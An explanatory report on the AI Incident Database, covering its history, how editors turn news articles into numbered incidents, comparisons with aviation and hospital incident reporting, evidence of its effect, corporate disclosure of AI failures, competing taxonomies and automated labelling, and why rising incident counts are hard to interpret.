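# The AI Incident Database and the practice of publicly cataloguing AI failures

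## What the AI Incident Database is and how it records a failure

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a free public catalogue of events in which an artificial intelligence system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. The entries range from fatal crashes of automated cars to wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, investment scams that use faked videos, and court filings that cite invented cases. Each event has a number, a short summary and the text of the documents, mostly news articles, in which the editors found it. Anyone can search the collection, download it or submit an article. The editors do not investigate the events themselves. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules for their work. Its governing principle is that the database records allegations that are already public, without ruling on whether each one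 is true.

### Origin and governance

In 2018, members of the Partnership on AI, an organisation funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and non-profits, wanted to draw up a classification of AI failures but had no collection of failures to classify. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, knew about aviation's accident databases. In written comments for TechTalks' *The AI Incident Database wants to improve the safety of machine learning*, he recalled committing at a Partnership meeting to build the equivalent for AI. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) dates the start of the work to late 2018.

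Catherine Olsson in the technology industry, Patrick Hall in legal practice, and Charlie Pownall in reputation management already kept their own lists of AI failures on Google Docs and GitHub. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, called these efforts admirable but hard to use. A developer working on a particular product had to page through links hoping to find something relevant, and each list reflected one person's view of what counted as a failure.

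According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, the research assistant Sam Yoon started from the lists of links that Olsson and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had assembled, drew search terms from them, and read the promising results on the first three pages of Google. Yoon left out hypothetical cases and cases without real harm. Because no law required anyone to report AI failures, the collection represented what its makers called "public incidents", those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. The Partnership opened the database to the public in November 2020 with more than 1,000 reports, and McGregor's paper on its design appeared the following year in the proceedings of AAAI, a leading AI conference.

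The database left the Partnership in 2022. Its leaders announced the change on 29 March in a job advertisement, *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (AI Incident Database, 2022). They reported that funding had grown fivefold and that they had formed a separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Schwartz (2022), in *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting*, described the Collaborative as the new non-profit behind the database and wrote that it reached full staffing on 12 July 2022. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $100,000 to maintain the database. Since February 2024 the Collaborative has also partnered with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety-testing group UL (AI Incident Database, *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future*, 2024).

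McGregor is the Collaborative's executive director, according to both his June 2026 article and the AI Incident Database's *About* page. The page also lists him as a director of the Digital Safety Research Institute, but that listing is probably out of date. His article names other posts but not that one, and the page's biography of him mentions the institute only as something he helped to start. He holds a non-voting emeritus seat on the Collaborative's board. The voting members are Heather Frase, Kristian Hammond and Patrick Hall, who kept one of the original lists.

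### Two older records as models

The first model for the AI Incident Database was the aviation database of the US National Transportation Safety Board. It records the location, weather, aircraft and phase of flight for each event, along with a searchable narrative, and investigators' reports are added once they are finished. Aviation also distinguishes accidents, which involve loss of life or substantial damage, from incidents, which substantially raise the risk of an accident. In McGregor's example, a small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew put it out at once, but an accident if it burns them while they do so.

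McGregor copied aviation's searchable record but not its two tiers, so an AI "incident" can be either a harm that occurred or one that was averted. He also had no equivalent of aviation's flight logs and expert investigators, so the AIID relies on what journalists, courts and companies have published. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) argue in *From Incidents to Insights* that the aviation model, which was built to avoid failures of implementation, also encourages people to look for technical causes first.

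The second model, from computer security, was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a list of publicly known software flaws that the MITRE Corporation maintains. It had 141,076 entries in 2020. Its main service is to give each flaw a number, so that software vendors, researchers and security tools can all refer to the same flaw. Other groups can also attach their own work to the number, as the designers of a widely used severity score have done. McGregor likewise wanted to give each AI failure a stable, citable number and leave classification to outsiders, who could each add a taxonomy (a set of labels) under their own name.

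That division of labour also suited the Partnership because its members were divided. They had once considered endorsing a Google competition to reduce bias in image recognition, but gave up because they could not agree whether anyone should be improving computer vision of people at all. The Partnership would have struggled to issue verdicts on incidents, but it could group the documents about each one under a number. At launch the incidents had no titles, partly because McGregor doubted that companies and campaigners would agree on the wording.

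He designed the search page for researchers and also for people about to build or release something. For example, a risk officer at a social network that planned to add automatic translation could search for "translate" and find Incident 72 among 40 reports. In that incident, a translation system turned a man's "good morning" into "attack them", and he was then arrested.

### From an article to an incident number

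In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC published a story about a patient who had agreed to let an AI "scribe" transcribe her appointment with a urologist. The tool added a false claim that she took illegal drugs. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* now lists the story as report 7975, attached to Incident 1695.

A contributor fills in a form with an article's web address, title, author, dates and full text. The database then calls the article an "incident report", a term it uses for source documents rather than events. Editors may remove menus and advertisements but may not reword the story. They then search existing records for the same names, places and phrases, in case the event already has a number.

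If it does not, the editors ask five questions about the material. Was there a specific event? Can they identify an AI system, even if they cannot name the model? Did the system help to cause the harm? Did someone or something suffer harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, or credibly come near it? Does at least one source support the essentials? For the third question, Atherton and McGregor recommend a but-for test, in which the editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The scribe case passes easily, because it involved one appointment, one tool, a false statement that would hardly have reached the file otherwise, and a distressed patient.

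The editors then write the database's own entry for the incident. They give it a past-tense title, with a cautious adverb where the facts rest on a source's word (the scribe "reportedly" added the claim), and a description of about 500 characters. They use the date of the event or, if that is unknown, the date of the first known harm. If neither is known, they use the article's publication date. Four more fields name the system, its alleged developer, whoever deployed it and the harmed parties. The event then has its incident number.

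Later reports about the same event are filed under that number. If a driverless taxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator opens an inquiry weeks afterwards, the regulator's notice is added to the original incident as another report. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, already had 18 reports at launch, and McGregor expected thousands once the public could contribute. He thought having many reports was useful because they preserved different views of how far technology or human error had caused the crashes. Their number also gave a rough measure of public interest, and their varied wording made the incident easier to find in a search. Editors match new reports to incidents by hand, which is slow. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, built a system that ranks existing incidents by their similarity to a new report, so that an editor would only have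 to check the most likely matches.

### Incidents, near harms and issues

The working definition of an AI incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Because the harm need only be alleged, the editors can act on a credible report before a court or regulator has ruled. A system is implicated if it played an important part, even if it was not the sole cause and did not malfunction. Fraud committed with a voice-cloning tool therefore qualifies even when the tool works perfectly.

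In a near harm, elsewhere called a near miss, something outside the AI system prevents the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually is not, because its safeguard worked. Similarly, a chatbot's invented legal citation is an incident if it appears in a court filing, but it stays out of the incident collection if a lawyer catches it in a private draft.

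The database classifies dangers that have not yet produced an event as "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed this category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), two years after the launch, when a backlog of such material had built up in the review queue. They had at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at checkpoints for Palestinians, but no known case of a misidentification. One could argue that the system's existence violated the right to privacy, but also that human guards would have harmed people at the checkpoint without it, in which case the system failed the but-for test. Filing the reports as an issue would bring them into the database without settling the argument. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, calls the corresponding category a "hazard". Paeth, Atherton and colleagues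 announced in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that the AIID would change its term to match, but the October 2026 guide still uses "issue".

Applying these rules takes a good deal of judgement. In 2023, an AI-generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket fooled thousands of people, and the Collaborative's staff and volunteers debated whether a joke could count as a harm, according to a profile by the Mozilla Foundation, one of the Collaborative's funders.

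### Where the method strains

Paeth and colleagues looked through more than 750 incidents for those that fitted the format badly, and found four sources of trouble.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Incident 101, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Outsiders cannot tell exactly when the faulty components entered the process or when the harm stopped, since many children went into foster care and the financial burden on families was severe. It is also arguable whether this is one incident or one for every family. For ongoing episodes, Atherton and McGregor now use the date of the earliest documented harm, which allows the record to be sorted by date even though the actual beginning remains unclear.

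A single fault can also harm many people in the same way. A translation system repeats its error for every user, and a chatbot with millions of users will mislead thousands of them even if it rarely invents facts. Editors could not write up every case, so McGregor and colleagues had introduced the "variant", an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as an incident already on file. Variants would be numbered under the original incident, so the second variant of Incident 50 would be 50.2, and they would need far less work. At the checkpoints, each misidentification after the first would be a variant. The scheme only works if someone can tell the events apart, which outsiders often cannot do. Car crash investigators, for example, sometimes publish a dozen or more crashes together without the technical detail needed to distinguish them.

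Harm spread across a whole society is even harder to record. Incident 348 concerns YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, though the effect on public life may be serious. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID chose to include such cases, but conceded that they were perhaps the hardest to compare with others. The 2026 guide is stricter and classes a source as an issue if it presents only a statistical disparity or an aggregate risk, without identifiable events. An entry like Incident 348 would be harder to admit under that rule.

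The last difficulty is that editors who work from public documents seldom learn which version of a model was running, how its owner had configured it, or how many people it affected. Paeth and colleagues think compulsory reporting would only partly fix this. A company may have kept no logs, or someone may have destroyed them, and customers may have altered the system after buying it. The but-for test also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. The editors mostly respond by marking allegations as allegations and not guessing who the developer is when no source names one.

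### Size

In November 2022, McGregor and colleagues described a database of more than 300 incidents and 2,000 reports. It had reached 500 incidents by May 2023 (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, *Editor's Story*, 2023), and in 2024 Paeth and colleagues worked with more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports. On those rounded figures, about 450 incidents but only about 1,000 reports were added between 2022 and 2024, so the newer entries rest on fewer documents than the older ones. The total had passed 1,200 incidents by November 2025, according to Virginia Commonwealth University's page *The AI Incident Database* (2025).

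*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest full count, 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions. The entries are numbered higher than that, and the newest in September 2026 was Incident 1697. The highest number is at best an upper limit on the total, because editors merge duplicates, retire the spare number and sometimes remove a record when the evidence of AI involvement proves too weak.

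Anyone can submit reports to the database. Of the 5,866 submissions, 934 were anonymous and 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom sent in articles they had happened to read. The leaderboard on the About page, which lists the same 934 anonymous submissions, credits Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, with 3,336, or about 57% of the total.

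## The case that a public record prevents repeated failures

McGregor started the database because he believed AI companies were repeating one another's mistakes. He argued that even well-meaning developers fail to imagine what can go wrong once people start using a system, and that they had nowhere to look up past failures. A searchable collection would give them real cases to plan for before a launch.

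In McGregor's example, a risk officer searches for "translate" and finds the case of a man arrested over a mistranslated greeting. The officer reads the attached reports and learns that no technique available in 2020 could rule out such an error. The company can still launch its translation feature, but it now has a reason to label each translated post as machine-translated, so that a reader who sees a threat knows to check the original. Labels don't make the translations more reliable, but they make a bad translation less likely to lead to an arrest.

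McGregor expected other people to search the database at other stages. A product manager planning a video recommender for children would find Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended unsuitable videos, and could write moderation rules into the product's requirements. An engineer working on a self-driving car's cameras would find Incident 36, in which a system in China shamed a woman for jaywalking after detecting her picture on the side of a bus. The engineer would know to include pictures of people in the safety tests.

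McGregor also valued that anyone can link to an entry. An employee who wants to slow a launch can send colleagues a documented harm, which is harder to dismiss than a hypothetical one. Once someone has listed the bad outcomes and circulated them, he wrote, a company can no longer proceed without knowing about them. *Representation and Imagination for Preventing AI Harms*, an early post on the database's blog, made the strongest claim. It conceded that more diverse engineering teams could have foreseen many harms without any real example, especially harms that fell unevenly by race or sex. For failures that nobody would have imagined, it presented the database as a way to "ensure they can only happen once".

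Developers seem to have blind spots. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) cites a 2019 survey by Holstein and colleagues in which over half of machine learning practitioners had discovered serious problems only after release. The paper also lists failures that recurred. Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled videos of Black men as primates in 2021. Tesla cars on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles in 2018 and a stationary roadworks vehicle in 2022.

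Feffer and colleagues blame such repetition largely on practitioners' lack of awareness, but their examples don't fit that explanation well. The gorilla case was notorious, and Tesla must have known about its own crashes. Both later failures also happened after the database opened. A developer may know about a failure but not know how to prevent it, or not want to pay for the fix. A catalogue is likely to help most with obscure cases that a developer could have missed.

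### How far the aviation comparison holds

McGregor's main evidence that records prevent harm comes from aviation. He credits much of the industry's growing safety to its shared database of accidents and incidents, and writes that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The figure comes from a personal blog post, *Aviation safety evolution (2019 update)* (Javier, 2020), which found that the five-year average fell from 3,218 to 40 deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres. The same post shows that fatal accidents per million flights fell only about 12-fold, from 6.35 to 0.51. Flights have grown longer, which lowers deaths per kilometre even if each flight is as likely to crash as before.

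Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT counted deaths per passenger boarding instead, and found that flying was about 39 times safer in 2018–2022 than in 1968–1977, according to MIT News (*Study: Flying keeps getting safer*). Barnett suggested several causes, including collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the beginnings of collision-avoidance systems to a reporting programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Reporting therefore explains some of the fall in deaths, but nobody has shown how much, and it may be impossible to separate the causes.

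The crash that led to ASRS is probably the best case for McGregor's argument. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline had told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

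NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it accounts of hazards and of their own mistakes, now usually more than 10,000 a month. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts with aviation experience screen each report within five working days. They may phone the sender, and they later remove all identifying details and destroy the original. They also alert whoever can fix a hazard. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather.

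People report their own errors partly because doing so protects them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will not fine them or suspend their licence for an inadvertent violation if they report it to NASA within ten days and have had no other violation in the previous five years. However, NASA passes reports of accidents or crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

McGregor took the accident database of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as a model. The U.S. Code, in *Civil aircraft accident investigations*, requires the board to investigate every civil aircraft accident. Its staff may enter property, inspect records and demand design data from manufacturers. After a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in January 2024, investigators established that four bolts were already missing when the airline received the aircraft. A database editor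 working from press reports could not have discovered that independently.

The board then recommends changes. It cannot impose them, but the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the board has closed.

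The AIID has none of these powers. It relies on published accounts, and nobody has to reply to an entry. Both aviation bodies admit they cannot count the accidents they have prevented, but they can point to a repainted marking or a recommendation carried out. The AIID makes no recommendations to follow up.

Aviation also keeps some of its most useful safety information private. Congress expected companies to hold back from voluntarily sharing safety data if the public could see and misinterpret it, so it shielded the data from disclosure (FAA, 2022). The AIID, by contrast, publishes the names of alleged developers and deployers. Aviation's history is a good argument for collecting and investigating failures, but a weaker one for doing so publicly and naming those involved.

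### What health care copied

Hospitals have already tried to borrow aviation's method. In aviation, finding one defective wire in one aircraft can set off checks across the whole industry. Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, recalls that hospitals hoped to find an "orange wire" of this kind. They built online forms, categories and databases to get the same result, but they had nothing like aviation's long history of routine investigation.

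Macrae notes that in 1989 British Airways had 47 four-drawer cabinets full of past investigations, most of them of only historical value. He thinks health care copied the record-keeping but not the investigating. A national system in England and Wales had 1.7 million reported incidents, about a fifth of which were falls, a problem that staff already knew about. "We collect too much and do too little," he concluded. In his view, a report should only trigger an inquiry, and people learn from the inquiry and from the changes they make afterwards.

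Macrae's article gives a specialist's diagnosis but does not measure whether reporting reduced harm. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, is more hopeful about the reports themselves and describes a method for drawing lessons from more than 50,000 free-text reports from primary care. Sehgal later called the impact of incident reporting systems mixed and listed a lack of lasting change among the obstacles.

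The comparison with AI is imperfect because Macrae was writing about staff who report to their own organisations, but his main objection applies more strongly to the AIID. A hospital can follow up a worrying report by interviewing the nurse and inspecting the equipment. The AIID's editors can do neither, so learning depends on a developer finding the entry and acting on it.

### Evidence of use and effect

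Feffer and colleagues ran the most direct test of the database, in the first lecture of a graduate course on the social and ethical implications of AI. Each student received a different page of ten incidents, chose one incident, and noted who was harmed, who was responsible and what happened afterwards. Teams of four then looked for an incident missing from the database and submitted it. Students answered one questionnaire before the 80-minute session and another within three days after it. Thirty-six students completed at least one, and 30 completed both.

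Two-thirds of the students felt more motivated to take the course afterwards, and none felt less so. Most of the rest said they had already been highly motivated or had already known of such incidents. The researchers also asked which value was most urgent in the use of AI. After the session, more students chose safety or accountability, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. But only six of the 30 chose accountability, and five of those six had previous training in AI ethics.

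One result supports McGregor's premise. Most students had learned about promising uses of AI from courses and research, but about worrying ones mainly from social media and personal experience. A catalogue of failures could fill that gap in their education.

The study is weak evidence that the database prevents harm. It had no control group, and two of the three researchers also taught the course, so some students may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. The shift towards safety may simply reflect how many car crashes the students read about. Most said they would consult the database again, but nobody checked whether they did. Above all, the study measured attitudes, and none of the students had a product to change.

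Outside the classroom, organisations have shown interest in the material and made some use of it. Large accounting firms, consultancies and law firms asked to collaborate before the database opened. In June 2026, McGregor wrote that *The Guardian* had relied on the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an industrial scale. He also credited the database with helping to lay the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework, which in turn led to work on incident standards at ISO and ETSI, two technical standards bodies.

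These are uses by journalists and officials. McGregor also says that the work has enabled engineers to build safer systems, but he names no product that a company altered, delayed or withdrew because of an entry. No documented case has come to light. Some may have happened unreported, since a risk officer who adds a warning label has little reason to announce it. But six years after the launch, the central claim about prevention still rests on plausible stories about users and an analogy with aviation.

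The evidence is better for other kinds of publicity. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found fewer injuries at US mines once operators had to publish safety records in their financial filings. After an independent audit published differences in AI systems' error rates between groups of people, the companies reduced those differences. In both cases the companies already had or could get the relevant facts, and disclosure put pressure on them to act.

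Pressure also seems to explain the product changes that Allmendinger and colleagues describe, which they attribute to regulators, courts or the press. The driverless taxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. The AIID might add to such pressure by keeping a case in public view, but nobody has measured whether it does.

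### Why companies keep their records to themselves

McGregor named the AIID's parent organisation the Responsible AI Collaborative because he expected companies and governments to collect incidents too and share them. In June 2026 he conceded that this had not happened the way he had hoped.

He says this is because a record of harm helps people who sue. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaiting the outcome. If a company writes an honest account of how its AI system hurt someone, the victim's lawyers may be able to demand it during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. The companies that best understand a failure therefore have a strong reason not to write it down.

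This is in tension with McGregor's 2020 argument, in which he praised linkable records because they make it hard to claim ignorance. That helps an engineer arguing for a safeguard, but it also helps a plaintiff trying to show that the company knew of the danger.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, in a form that does not add to their liability. Many already hold user complaints and bug reports that serve some of the same purposes. The advice is realistic and could make each company's products safer, but it keeps the lessons inside the company, just as the airline's warning stayed with its own pilots before the TWA crash. McGregor also wants AI to adopt aviation's blameless culture, which has legal support from the FAA's waiver of penalties and from the U.S. Code, which bars lawyers from using any part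 of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages.

McGregor thinks governments should start with AI security incidents, because they have long coordinated information about software flaws and companies generally accept that this serves their interests too. A register of harms is harder to establish because it could increase the liabilities of powerful firms. He suggests building capacity with security incidents, labelling them clearly as security cases, and perhaps broadening the collection later. A government that followed this plan would not at first record wrongful arrests or false medical notes.

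A study by Allmendinger and colleagues suggests that companies volunteer little about AI failures. The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from the AIID and two other databases and compared them with US securities filings, in which listed companies must warn investors of material risks. They used language models to sort the incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and checked the models' labels against a human's. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. In half of these, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

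The low reporting rate fits McGregor's explanation but does not prove it. Companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so they may lawfully omit a harm that costs them little. Their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. The rate for privacy and discrimination harms, where victims can more easily sue, fell in between. The threat of lawsuits may therefore encourage companies to warn of risks in general terms but discourage them from describing particular events.

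General warnings have become much more common. The share of incidents whose risk type went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies broadened their warnings after the release of ChatGPT. But companies seldom seem to have added warnings in response to their own failures. Of 1,049 incidents involving a risk that the company had not previously disclosed, only 99 were followed by a disclosure in its next round of filings.

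## Whether the incidents can be classified, compared and counted

Comparing incidents with securities filings required sorting thousands of records by type of risk and deciding which ones described the same event. Most statistics drawn from the AIID depend on similar decisions, and the database has no official scheme for making them. When the database added its first taxonomy, McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that it did not offer "one canonical source of truth". He expected reasonable people to classify the same incident differently for good reasons. The database therefore hosts several taxonomies without endorsing any of them, just as it keeps several reports of one event.

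### One arrest under two taxonomies

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, supplied that first taxonomy, and its students labelled every incident then in the database. Mia Hoffman and Heather Frase published a new version in 2023. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists the new version's four requirements for an event to count as AI harm: someone or something harmed, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Annotators separate tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which usually cannot be observed directly and often depends on social norms. They also record whether the entry describes a harm event, a near miss or an issue.

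The second taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), is for people who want to know why a system failed. Pittaras and McGregor designed it to record the system's goal, the technique it used and the technical fault that led to the harm (*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, 2022). News reports nearly always make the goal clear, but they often omit the technique and seldom establish the cause. Annotators therefore look up earlier incidents with the same goal and draw on what specialists know about such systems. They mark each label "known" or "potential", link it to a passage in the reports and write down their reasoning. On the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were only "potential" and the average incident had 3.8 failure causes, so a typical entry is closer to a list of possible causes than to an established explanation.

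Incident 72, the mistranslated "good morning", can be classified under both. In CSET's terms it is a harm event because it ended in an arrest, though the type of harm is less obvious. The harm was intangible if the main wrong was the violation of the man's rights, but an annotator who counted his time in custody as an observable loss could reasonably call it tangible.

Pittaras and McGregor use the same incident as their worked example. They label the system's goal "Translation", which annotators can take straight from the articles. To label the technique and the cause of the failure, annotators have to look at other translation failures and ask specialists how such systems are built. They could list skewed training data as a cause, but only as "potential" unless a report confirmed it. The GMF labels don't record that police arrested anyone, and the CSET labels would give an engineer little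 idea of what to fix.

By 2024, annotators had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 incidents and the GMF taxonomy to 188, according to Paeth and colleagues. The database then held more than 750 incidents, so each taxonomy covered between 25% and 30% of them. In 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues found that the optional fields were still filled in inconsistently. A total based on these labels would mostly reflect which incidents the annotators had labelled.

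GMF also fits some incidents badly, because it classifies technical faults and a deepfake used in a scam may not involve one. Booth (2026) reported for TIME, in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined since 2023.

### Disagreement and automatic labels

CSET refined its definitions and examples over several rounds to make annotators more consistent. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it, partly because people's culture and experience affect how they judge harm. Intangible harm was especially difficult because annotators often cannot tell whether it occurred or only might have.

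*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, measures a similar problem. It reports agreement between its annotators using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for how the system had failed, so people seem to find it somewhat easier to agree on what happened to a victim than on why.

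Simon Mylius, a researcher now working with MIT FutureTech, tried to solve the coverage problem by having a language model read the reports and assign the labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented this as a proof of concept. It has since become the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 AIID incidents according to its front page (*How is AI harming us?*). The model sorts incidents by type of risk and rates their severity in each of 13 categories of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from CSET, and the tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation.

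The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as much as two human experts agree with each other. That is encouraging, but human experts are not especially consistent on this material. According to the same page, voluntary submissions bias the sample, which better labelling cannot correct. Because the model rates incidents one at a time, it also misses harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs.

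Mengesha and colleagues ran a small test of a similar tool. People and a language model judged whether AIID incidents matched two precisely worded questions, one about injuries or damage involving self-driving cars and one about chatbots and self-harm. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which has the same reference points as alpha. On the car question, kappa averaged 0.56 between pairs of people and 0.69 between the model and a person. On the chatbot question, the averages were 0.68 and 0.81. The model did worse on one important part of the car question, whether the relevant harm had occurred, with a kappa of 0.51 against people, compared with 0.80 among people. The test used three or four human raters per question and a single run of the model, so it can catch gross errors but cannot establish that the model is as good as a person.

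### The OECD's monitor and its larger total

The OECD runs its own catalogue, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which began in 2023. Its documents show that people from the AIID helped shape the definitions behind it. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) thank Kevin Paeth for initial research and drafting, and name McGregor and Frase among the experts who gave feedback. The wording itself draws heavily on an earlier OECD note and on the definition of a serious incident then proposed for the EU's AI Act.

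The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, whereas the AIID counts them as incidents.

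The AIID contributed more directly to the OECD's common reporting framework, a template for national authorities and anyone else who reports incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) drew 88 possible criteria from four sources. These were the AIID, with its CSET and GMF taxonomies, and three OECD projects: AIM, a framework for classifying AI systems, and a portal for product recalls. The final template has 29 criteria, ten of which appeared in at least three of the four sources.

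Only seven of the 29 are compulsory. A reporter must give a title, a description, the AI system's role, the severity and type of harm, supporting material and some information about themselves. The date, the country and the names of the system and its developer are all optional. This makes reporting easier, but a valid report could lack the facts needed to place it in a trend or match it with another report. Perset and colleagues also say that the OECD and the AIID continue to collaborate, and suggest that when AIM opens to public submissions, it could learn from the AIID's vetting process.

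For now, AIM relies on automation, and the published steps of its process include no human editor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day involve AI. One language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The larger model then classifies the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label among them. Another model writes a summary and compares it with the ten most similar entries in AIM to decide whether the event is new.

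AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". A death, a lawsuit months later and a settlement the following year could therefore be counted as three incidents in AIM, whereas AIID editors would file all three under one incident number.

The totals in AIM and the AIID are hard to compare. At the same point in 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, against 1,460 incidents in the AIID. Some of the gap is probably due to AIM's wider search, since the AIID depends on people sending in articles. But AIM also contains many duplicates and articles about general trends rather than single events, which inflate its total. The AIID occasionally groups several related events under one title, which lowers its total.

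Allmendinger and colleagues had to remove such duplicates when they combined both databases with a third, AIAAIC. They merged records that shared an AIID number or an article's web address, then used a language model to judge which of the remaining records described the same incident. Some duplicates probably remain, because the researchers told the model to keep doubtful cases separate. They preferred leaving a duplicate to losing an incident through a wrong merge.

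The choice of database can also determine what a study finds. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* drew 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents from AIM and 47 from the AIID.

### Why a rising count need not mean rising danger

Booth reported that AIID incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had passed the 2024 total. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page describes an "exponential increase", but states that published cases are probably a small subset of all incidents. Atherton, the AIID's lead editor, told Booth that the rise partly reflected closer media scrutiny.

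Mengesha and colleagues, who include McGregor and Mylius, develop this objection. A count of incidents combines three quantities, which can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded

Exposure means the number of opportunities for harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. If chatbot use triples and journalists become twice as likely to report a bad conversation, the count rises sixfold even though each conversation is as safe as before. The count alone cannot show whether use, reporting or safety changed.

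The database probably records a small share of harms involving AI, because each harm has to pass through six stages. Someone must notice it, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives and get that record to a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. If half the harms that reached each stage passed it, one in 64 would be recorded.

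Some harms are much more likely to be reported than others. A shocking chatbot reply in the United States can go viral within hours. But if a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes, the victims may never learn why lenders refused them, and journalists may never hear of it. McGregor warned in 2021 that most people who submitted reports lived in English-speaking countries. He added that early contributors from the Partnership's member organisations had helped to put companies such as Google and Facebook among the most reported.

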